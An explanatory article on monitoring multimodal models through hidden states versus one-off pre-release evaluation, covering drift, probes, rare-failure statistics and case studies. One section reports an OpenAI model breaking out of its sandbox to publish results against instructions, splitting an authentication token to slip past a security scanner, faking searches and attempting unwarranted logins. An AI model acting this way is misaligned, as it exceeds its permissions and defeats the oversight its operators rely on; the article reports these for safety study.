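# Monitoring Large Multimodal Models from the Inside, and How Monitoring Differs from One-Off Evaluation

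## The parts of a multimodal model and what can be read inside it

A large multimodal model combines a language model with an encoder for images, and sometimes for sound or video, so that it can answer in text about these inputs as well as about text. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents and charts, and operate software from screenshots. Between the input and the answer, the model computes a very large number of intermediate values, and researchers have learned to link some of these to recognisable meanings, such as a bus, the colour red or a harmful request. Monitoring from the inside means measuring those values repeatedly, both while developers retrain the model and while customers use it, with a rule for what happens when a measurement is abnormal. The more familiar practice is to test only the answers of a finished model before release.

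Most of the research on how internals change over time has used text-only language models. The language half of a multimodal model is the same kind of network, so the methods carry over, though the numerical results may not.

### From image to answer

Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of a street with a red bus in it and asks, "What colour is the bus?" Most current models process the two inputs with a visual encoder, a connector and a language model, and *Vision Inference Former* (2026) treats this arrangement as the prevalent one. The encoder, a network usually trained beforehand on images, divides the photograph into small patches and produces a list of numbers, or vector, for each. The connector, often a network of only two or three layers, converts these vectors into ones that fit the language model's input, called image tokens. A tokenizer splits the question into words and pieces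 of words, and a lookup table supplies one vector for each piece. The language model receives all of these vectors in a single sequence, typically with the image first, and each place in the sequence is a token position.

The number of image tokens per photograph depends on the model's design. In the captioning model that Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues studied most closely (*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, 2024), the connector compresses every image into 10 tokens. Gemma3-4B, which Gulati and Raval fine-tuned (*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, 2026), turns an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 256 tokens. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so larger images produce more tokens. Image tokens often far outnumber text tokens, sometimes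 by a factor of 20 (*AdaptVision*, 2025).

The language model itself is a stack of layers: 32 in Parekh and colleagues' captioning model, 36 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. For every layer and every token position there is one vector, the hidden state, which many papers call an activation. An image of 256 tokens therefore passes through Qwen3-VL-8B as 9,216 hidden states, before anyone counts the question. Each layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. With ℓ for the layer and p for the position,

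h(ℓ+1, p) = h(ℓ, p) + a(ℓ, p) + m(ℓ, p)

Here a is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from position p and the positions before it, and m is the output of a small network that works on position p alone. The running sum is called the residual stream, so a hidden state at layer 20 contains the total of what all earlier layers have added.

Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so image tokens that come before the question cannot contain information about it. Information about the bus's colour has to pass to the later positions where the model composes its answer. The hidden states at those positions combine information from the image and the text. Parekh and colleagues took their readings at one of these positions, the one from which the model produced the word they were studying.

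After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one set of weights for each token (a word or word piece) in the vocabulary. This gives one number per token, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. If "red" has the highest probability, the model will normally output "red", add it to the sequence and repeat the computation for the next token, until it produces an end marker.

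Researchers also use the unembedding matrix in a crude reading method called the logit lens. They multiply a hidden state from a middle layer by the matrix and look at the words with the highest scores. The method works badly on image tokens. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 15 multimodal models, and a judge model found a fitting description for only 24% of image tokens. Comparing the same hidden states with hidden states from about three million written captions raised the figure to 68%, so an image token that looks meaningless under the logit lens may be readable with another method.

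Some recent models feed image information into the language model at more than one point. Qwen3-VL supplies image tokens at the input and also adds image features to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers, an idea taken from an earlier model, DeepStack. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which entry points matter by giving them contradictory versions of one photograph, with an object red at one and blue at the other, and asking for the object's colour. In DeepStack, 63% of answers changed when only the later entry points received the recoloured object, against 5% when only the first did. The 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL showed the reverse, with the first entry point changing 65–74% of answers and the later ones changing none. So a monitor that reads only the image tokens at the input would miss most of what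 decides a colour answer in DeepStack, but would do well in Qwen3-VL. The design alone doesn't show which entry point matters, so someone has to run the test on the model in question.

### From a hidden state to a concept score

In this field, a concept is a direction or cluster in the space of hidden states that researchers can link to a meaning using example images and words. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

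Suppose the average hidden state over many photographs of buses is (3, 5, 1), and over photographs of other vehicles (0, 1, 1). The difference, (3, 4, 0), is a direction for "bus". Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The concept score of any new hidden state is its projection onto this direction: multiply number by number and add. If the street photograph gives (2, 3, 7), its score is

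0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 7 = 3.6

The average bus photograph scores 5.8 and the average photograph of another vehicle scores 0.8, so the street scene lies 56% of the way from "other vehicle" to "bus". The 7 would not affect the score at any size, because it lies at right angles to the direction.

Suppose a developer now fine-tunes the model, and the same photograph gives (2.3, 3.4, 7). The score rises to 4.1, a shift of 0.5, or 10% of the distance between the two averages. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure, averaged over many images, tokens and layers. Its unit is meaningful because a shift of 100% would mean that unrelated images had moved as far as the gap between images with the concept and images without it.

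All of this assumes that the concept lies along a straight line. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat that as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also point out that a direction that works may be only one of several ways the model encodes the concept. A high score shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to alter the hidden state along the direction and check whether the answer changes.

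Researchers can find directions by averaging over labelled examples or by learning a concept dictionary, in which an algorithm finds the directions itself. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and gives a score for one property, such as harmful intent. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. This takes little enough computation to run in live products.

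### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, usually to suit it to a task. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. The common cheaper method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for text-only models. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it. For an input vector x, the output becomes

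h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. A and B have far fewer weights than W₀ because they are thin, and developers set how thin with a number called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues put the trainable share as low as 0.01% of the model's weights. After training, a developer can permanently add BA to W₀, which keeps the model the same size and speed as the original.

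A small add-on can still affect inputs that have nothing to do with its training task. BA multiplies the same x that W₀ does, at every token of every input, so it changes the layer's output unless it maps x to zero. Training on the task alone gives no reason to expect outputs for unrelated images and questions to stay the same. Full fine-tuning can also affect unrelated inputs, because all inputs share the weights.

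Training a multimodal model on text can change how it represents images, because both pass through the same layers. Amjith and colleagues instructed one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, the teacher, to love something, such as owls or the colour crimson, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained other copies on the numbers with rank-8 LoRA. The training data contained no images and did not mention the teacher's favourite, and the visual encoder did not change. In 53 of the 56 trained copies, the hidden states for 160 unrelated images still moved towards that favourite. The average shift was 5.4% for animals and colours and 24% for patterns. The mechanism seems fairly crude. The researchers averaged the change at text tokens and added that one constant vector to every token of the original model, which shifted the images' hidden states in the same direction, about twice as far.

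Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B with LoRA on racist commentary about photographs of faces, then asked it ordinary questions about unrelated pictures. A judge model rated the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, roughly how harmful the answer was. The average score rose from about 1 before fine-tuning to 71 after.

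How far such effects spread depends on the mix of training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned text-only models and found that how fine-tuning changed the hidden states over the first five tokens of random web text was often enough to identify its subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this trace. Experiments with very narrow data, which are common in this literature, therefore probably exaggerate what a monitor would find after a routine update.

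*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that LoRA made Qwen3-VL 8B better at answering questions about diagrams while probe results stayed largely the same. The paper leaves open whether the model had only learned to use information it already held or the probes failed to detect a change. Where the researchers trained only the language model, the encoder's output was identical before and after, so a monitor attached to the encoder would have registered no change. The size of an internal change also doesn't necessarily show how much it matters. In text-only models, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that the layers that changed most were largely not the layers that drove performance on the task.

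### Evaluation, monitoring and the counting of errors

A one-off evaluation tests a fixed model on a chosen set of inputs at one time, usually before release. Monitoring measures a model repeatedly or continuously during training or use, with a rule for what happens when a reading is abnormal. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, define monitoring more loosely, as any type of measurement of a system after deployment. We include the rule in our definition because readings protect people only if they lead to action. Supervision adds the people and powers needed to stop a training run, block an answer or withdraw a version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also pairs monitoring with intervention.

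Drift is a measured change from a stated reference. It can come from a change in the model, as in the bus example, where the weights changed and the photograph stayed the same. It can also come from a change in the inputs. If users start sending photographs taken at night, the average "bus" score may fall even though the weights are the same.

The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it sets off an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that do not. Suppose a probe gives four harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe misses one of the four harmful requests (a false-negative rate of 25%) and flags one of the five harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold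 to 0.25 catches all the harmful requests but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, so the AUROC is 0.85. Barez and colleagues cite probes that scored above 0.99 at detecting when a hidden trigger had set off bad behaviour planted in a text-only model. Standard safety training had failed to remove that behaviour.

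### What a monitor can read, and who has the access

A monitor can draw on four kinds of material. One is written reasoning, the text that many models produce before their answer. It is technically an output, but it should be listed separately because providers can withhold it.

| Material | Access needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: images, questions, instructions | Request logs, or a checkpoint that requests pass through | The provider; a customer, for its own traffic |
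| Hidden states | The weights and the hardware to run them, or a provider that exposes the values | The developer; anyone who runs an open-weight model |
| Written reasoning | A model that produces it and a provider that returns it unabridged | The developer; anyone who runs an open-weight model; some outsiders, in part |
| Outputs: answers and actions | Permission to use the model, or its logs | The provider; a customer, for its own traffic |

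To compare hidden states before and after fine-tuning, the monitoring team must be able to run both versions of the model, which is more than the table suggests. The Singapore Consensus warns of a different weakness in written reasoning, which may not match what the model goes on to do and could mislead overseers who rely on it.

Access to a model is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but sources define "grey-box" differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes some hidden states in grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to prompts, logs and records of tool use but not the model's internals, which is what a company that builds on another company's model typically has. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses it for a model that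 returns probabilities along with its answers. A contract for "grey-box access" could therefore allow internal monitoring or rule it out.

In practice, what people can read inside a model depends on whether they hold its weights. Internal teams may have full access, while outside researchers often work from inputs and outputs alone, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders get written reasoning mostly through short, limited pilots, and that their access to internals is highly limited. A customer of a closed model can usually see and monitor only its own inputs and the outputs it receives. For anything inside the model, it depends on what the provider measures and is willing to disclose.

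## Why passing an evaluation does not settle how a model behaves later

A developer with full access to the weights can read every hidden state before release, but only for one version of the model and only on inputs that someone picked. Whether the results still hold a month later depends on what has changed since then and on how rare the failures are, because a short test can easily miss a rare one.

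### What each practice estimates

Write M for a fixed model and D for the population of inputs from which the testers draw. A one-off evaluation estimates

r(M, D) = the probability that M fails on an input drawn from D

Evaluators often don't specify which population of questions their results are meant to cover. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation (2026) separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because a different sample of questions could have given a different result. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Even the larger population of questions may differ considerably from what users send.

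Monitoring estimates a quantity that has a date attached:

r(t) = the probability that the system S(t) fails on an input drawn from D(t)

S(t) is everything that handles a request at time t: the weights, the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions, placed before each conversation), the tools the model can call and any filters around it. D(t) is what users send at that time. Suppose a developer tests the bus model in spring on sharp daytime photographs. By winter the developer has fine-tuned it again, users are sending darker pictures, and a new version of the phone app shrinks each image before uploading it. The spring result is still correct for the system tested then, but nobody uses that system any more.

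A concept score computed from a model's hidden states once, before release, is part of a one-off evaluation, not monitoring. It has the same limits as a score for the model's answers.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and testers try n requests drawn at random. The chance that they see no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

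(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use it for any n above 30 when they read reports of operations with no complications.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could then produce up to 10,000 failures daily, and the clean test result would be unsurprising. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests. A failure that affects one request in 100,000 would occur about 100 times a day on this service, but 3,000 tests would have only a 3% chance of catching it even once.

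The rule assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the same population as the live requests, but safety tests seldom are. The failure rate in ordinary use may be far below the bound if testers choose unusually hard prompts, or above it if they leave out a kind of input that users send, such as photographs of handwritten notes.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons a model can pass an evaluation and still fail in deployment. The first is distribution shift, where live inputs differ from test inputs. The second is scale. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a test can miss failures even when its inputs are representative.

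Monitoring helps with both, but how much depends on how many requests it covers. A monitor that checks all 10 million requests has a large sample from the right population. One that samples 3,000 requests a day can establish only the same 0.1% bound for that day as the test set did, and the bound is weaker still if the detector misses half of the failures.

A continuous measurement gives more information per test than a pass or a fail. If the bus score has a standard deviation of 2 across photographs, its average over 3,000 photographs has a standard error of 2/√3,000, or about 0.04, so a shift of 0.5 would be easy to detect. Someone would still have to find out whether the shift leads to a failure.

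### Predicting live behaviour before release

Evaluators have tried to close the gap by improving evaluation itself. Jones and colleagues put the same query to a model many times and record the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Many queries that a model nearly always refuses have a small but nonzero elicitation probability. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. If q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then −log q(n) falls as a power of n.

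As an invented example, suppose the level is 10⁻⁸ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a quarter with each further factor of ten. That gives 10⁻⁴·⁵ for one query in 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴ for one in 100,000. A person who found that last query and kept repeating it would get the harmful answer about once in 2,400 tries, although no query in the original test came close to producing it.

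The researchers tried this on Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. In their wider tests of the single worst query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error. The method assumes that test and live queries come from the same population, so it accounts for a larger number of queries but not for a change in the kind of queries, known as distribution shift.

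Hidden states can reduce the computation needed to find rare failures. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model write many answers and periodically shift computation towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the failure, judging this from the model's internal representations. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling gives. Both studies used text-only tasks.

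The most direct check of pre-release predictions against live use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers graded real traffic the same way and compared the rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

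They compared this simulation with a conventional test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. For types of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the conventional test got the direction of change right 54% of the time, little better than chance, while the simulation got it right 92% of the time. So when a developer reports an improved score on prompts chosen for being difficult, that score may be weak evidence of whether a problem will become more or less common in ordinary use.

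The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been under the previous model, partly because many of them did. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. On a service with 10 million requests a day, the predicted rate would mean 170 cases a day and the live rate 3,520. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences, and they expect engineering work to remove much of the mismatch.

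For a typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single release than between successive releases, though the types that varied most showed the opposite pattern. Williams and colleagues caution that changes to system prompts during a release confound this comparison. This matters to anyone who wants to know the effect of new weights. It matters much less to the case for monitoring, because users interact with the whole system and a change in the rate affects them even if a new system prompt caused it.

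None of these results covers images, because the researchers excluded conversations with file attachments. They also warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

### A failure the tests had not captured

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes one of the company's own models, built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company then allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

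In one incident, a model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox that should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one found a weakness in the sandbox after about an hour and published its submission. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

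In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner stopped the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

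The length of the evaluation mattered in the first incident, because a test that ended after half an hour would have shown the model staying inside its sandbox. In the second, each action could pass as acceptable on its own, so checking actions one at a time was the wrong method.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

- It wrote new adversarial evaluations based on the failures, and found that improvement on these led to safer behaviour in live use.
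- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, which had been a weakness.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done in a long session.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions it missed to be low severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if the command had not timed out. Another was an attempt to log in to other employees' machines without good reason. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before publication.

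OpenAI's account is very direct evidence that a model can pass its tests and then fail in use. It is weaker evidence of how well the repair worked. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't apply the rule of three to the quiet weeks that followed. It also gives no catch rates for the old and new safeguards. The replays were imperfect too, because the model didn't always repeat what it had attempted. The monitor OpenAI describes follows actions, and OpenAI doesn't mention hidden states or image inputs.

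In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi gives the company credit for pausing and for publishing, but objects to its approach. Thezvi argues that a model that works around its restrictions to finish a task has a basic fault, and that catching each attempt can't be a medium- or long-term solution if the attempts keep getting better. Thezvi also argues that iterative deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they only patch one symptom after another. This seems right, but it concerns what should follow an alarm, and the monitoring did show that there was something to fix. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a combination of alignment tests, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring, from training through to external deployment.

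### What practitioners find difficult

OpenAI owned the model, kept the logs and could switch off access, but most organisations that run AI systems have less control. Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, is the broadest record so far of what such organisations find difficult. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. It also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following their citations. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team arrived at six categories of monitoring.

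| Category | Question | One difficulty reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Detecting drift and declining performance |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how users and systems influence each other |
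| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, rules and policies? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

Reading hidden states would mostly serve the functionality and security categories. It would do nothing for scattered logs, for instance.

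Other difficulties affect all six categories. Rao and colleagues found no trusted standards for monitoring methods, little direct view into models' components and reasoning, and poor sharing of information about incidents. Cost and a shortage of qualified staff also make monitoring harder, as does privacy, because the logs that monitoring needs may contain personal data. Participants disagreed or were unsure about basic questions, such as who should do the monitoring and how often. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Under the definition used here, an organisation without a clear plan for responding to anomalies is measuring but not yet monitoring.

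Two of the reported problems directly concern drift. Teams often have no agreed baseline and no threshold for how far a reading can move from it before someone acts. They also lack correct answers to check against, because in live use these tend to be late, expensive or unavailable. A company whose users upload millions of photographs, for example, has no list of what is in them, whereas an evaluator who writes the questions can usually write the answers too.

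The report is a collection of views and does not cover how often monitoring fails. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed since.

### What evaluation does better

Monitoring live use can detect a failure only after the model has begun to fail, which is too late for some failures. For example, Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give instructions for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A responsible developer would not wait to learn this from customers' use. Testers can pose such cases in a closed environment as often as needed. Williams and colleagues also see a role for conventional stress tests, because a sample of ordinary traffic contains few extreme situations.

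Evaluations also allow fair comparison, because a fixed test gives every model the same inputs. In live use, two models' failure rates may differ because their users ask different things. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, names scale and consistency across models as the strengths of automated evaluation. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a multimodal programme that tests models on images and text their developers have never seen and scores them all the same way. Its three test sets contain 641 trials on quantum devices, 3,000 on public safety scenes and 10,000 on genome data. Keeping the data secret prevents a model from having trained on the answers, although it may still recognise that it is being tested.

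Evaluation and monitoring also contribute to each other. OpenAI turned failures from live use into new evaluations, and rerunning a fixed set of test images on every new version of a model makes an evaluation part of monitoring. The table shows how the two practices differ when used separately.

| | One-off evaluation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does this version behave on these inputs? | Is the system changing, or going wrong now? |
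| Timing | Once, usually before release | Repeatedly, during training or use |
| Inputs | Chosen, often with known answers; may be dangerous | Live requests, often without known answers, or a fixed set rerun on each version |
| Reference | A pass mark or another model | A saved earlier version or a normal period |
| Statistics | A rate with a margin of error; after n clean tests, an upper bound of about 3/n | A series of readings with a threshold, false alarms and misses |
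| Action | Release, delay or retrain | Investigate, block, pause or roll back |

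## Choosing a reference model, test inputs and places to read

In the bus model example, the developer fine-tuned the model again between spring and winter, and users began to send darker pictures. If the "bus" readings from live use are lower in December than in May, the developer can't tell from those readings alone which change is responsible. They can find out with two extra runs if they have kept the old model and some of the old pictures.

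### Separating a changed model from changed inputs

Write f(M, D) for a concept frequency, the share of images in set D that score above a fixed cut-off for the concept in model M. Let M₀ and D₀ be the reference model and reference images, and M₁ and D₁ the current ones. Then

effect of the changed model = f(M₁, D₀) − f(M₀, D₀)

effect of the changed inputs = f(M₀, D₁) − f(M₀, D₀)

The first line holds the pictures fixed, so only the model can cause a difference, while the second holds the model fixed. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) make both comparisons in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*. They ran the same images through LLaVA, a widely used open multimodal model, before and after fine-tuning. They also ran two sets of examples through a single model and subtracted one set's average hidden state from the other's. They used this difference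 to steer the model's answers, but the same subtraction measures input drift.

Suppose the developer has 1,000 photographs from each season and finds these frequencies for "bus":

| | Spring photographs | Winter photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 13% |
| Current model | 17% | 11% |

Users have seen the reading fall 9 points, from 20% to 11%. Fine-tuning lowers it by 3 points on the spring photographs, and switching from spring to winter photographs lowers it by 7 points in the reference model. These add up to 10 points rather than 9 because fine-tuning lowers the reading by only 2 points on the winter photographs.

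A one-point mismatch is harmless, but a large one would be a warning. A fine-tuned model that fails only on dark pictures would look normal on the spring photographs, and the reference model would look normal on the winter ones. Only the bottom right cell, for the fine-tuned model on winter photographs, would be off, so all four cells are worth filling in. The table doesn't show why the reference model's winter frequency is lower. The winter pictures may contain fewer buses, or the model may be worse at recognising them in the dark, and someone has to look at the pictures to find out.

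The comparison between models is more precise than the one for input drift because every photograph goes through both models. Suppose 40 of 1,000 photographs lose the concept after fine-tuning and 10 gain it. The net loss is 3 points, with a standard error of about √(40 + 10)/1,000, or 0.7 points. With two separate samples of 1,000, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the same loss could easily be chance. Input drift can't be measured with pairs because the winter and spring photographs are different, so detecting small shifts takes larger samples. The team should also record how many photographs lose the concept and how many gain it. If 100 lose it and 100 others gain it, the frequency stays at 20% although the model has changed considerably.

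### What to keep as the reference

The reference has to be a saved model, because a model's name may not refer to the same thing a year later. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had text-only models decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. A year after the September 2025 test, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini used to access it. The fourth still had the same identifier, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Providers' notice periods for such changes ranged from zero to six months.

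A customer of a closed model can still make the first comparison if it has stored the old model's answers to a fixed set of pictures. It sends the same pictures to the new model and compares the answers. But the customer can't send new pictures to the old model once the provider has switched it off, so to measure input drift it would need another model that it holds itself, such as an open-weight image encoder. Any model will do as long as it stays the same.

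The saved copy should include everything between the uploaded file and the hidden state: the encoder, the connector, the code that resizes images, the tokenizer and the system prompt. If a developer saves only the weights and then changes the resizing code on its server, both models will receive the newly resized pictures, and neither comparison will reveal the change.

Developers also have to decide which version to save. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe two situations. In one, a company keeps fine-tuning a released model and wants to notice drastic side effects. In the other, a regulator wants to know whether the model on offer still behaves like the one it certified. The regulator needs the certified version. For the company, it seems better to use the last approved release as the main reference, because small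 changes can accumulate unnoticed if each update is compared only with the one before. If ten updates each lower a concept's frequency by 1 point and the alarm is set at 3 points, the total falls by 10 points without an alarm. It also seems better to keep the intermediate versions, so that the team can find out which update caused a change.

### Input drift in breast screening

Breast screening provides a well-documented case of input drift, though the model was an image classifier, not a large multimodal model. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The system scored 9,266 cases, but the clinics did not use its scores to decide which women to call back for further tests.

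The researchers set the system's threshold for each of the two screening services using older images, from around 2016. After about two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The plan allowed the system's recall rate to exceed the first reader's by at most 2 percentage points, so the researchers made the thresholds stricter. For the rest of the study, the system's rates were 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the first reader at both services, so the second service still missed the target.

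Google's system kept the same weights and distinguished cancers from healthy cases equally well on the old and new images, with an AUROC of 0.98 for individual breasts on both. Because AUROC ignores the threshold, a team that tracked only AUROC would have missed that the system flagged more than twice as many women as the human reader. Kelly and colleagues watched the recall rate because it was available at once, whereas confirmed outcomes take much longer.

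The researchers could not attribute the drift to a single cause. New equipment probably contributed. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of cases from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% from an older one. But the human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the share of women with cancer differed between the first and second parts of the study. Large swings from week to week made any trend hard to see.

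Hospitals may not notice when their images change. For *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems*, Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen (2025) collected data on 497 systems in the UK. They found between two and seven versions of the acquisition software in use on each of the seven machine models, and warn that such differences may affect AI results. Recording the device and software version with each reading takes little effort and lets a team check whether a shift began with an upgrade. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes an existing system, CheXstray, that combines this kind of file data with predicted probabilities and learned image features, and compares recent cases with a reference set.

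*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three methods of detecting drift on X-rays, including some from the period when COVID-19 emerged. It found that performance alone was not a good proxy for drift in the inputs, and that detection depended heavily on sample size.

### Why the test inputs must include images

Comparing models can reveal only changes that affect the chosen test inputs. A team could miss some changes if it used only written prompts, which are easy to prepare and already make up many safety tests. Gulati and Raval demonstrated this in a February 2026 experiment.

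Gulati and Raval's training data had about 1,800 pairs, each with a face photograph and a leading question, such as whether a teenager was already involved in street crime. Two other language models had written the questions and racist answers to them. Gulati and Raval trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 of these examples in a single pass, using LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256. They then tested it on two sets unrelated to the training data, one of 250 everyday photographs with questions about them and one of 150 written prompts on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

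The judge was another multimodal model, GLM-4.6V, and only the worst of three answers to each question counted. The average misalignment scores, out of 100, were:

| LoRA rank | Questions with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |

At rank 8, a team that tested only with written prompts would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though the score on questions with images had risen from about 1 to 39.

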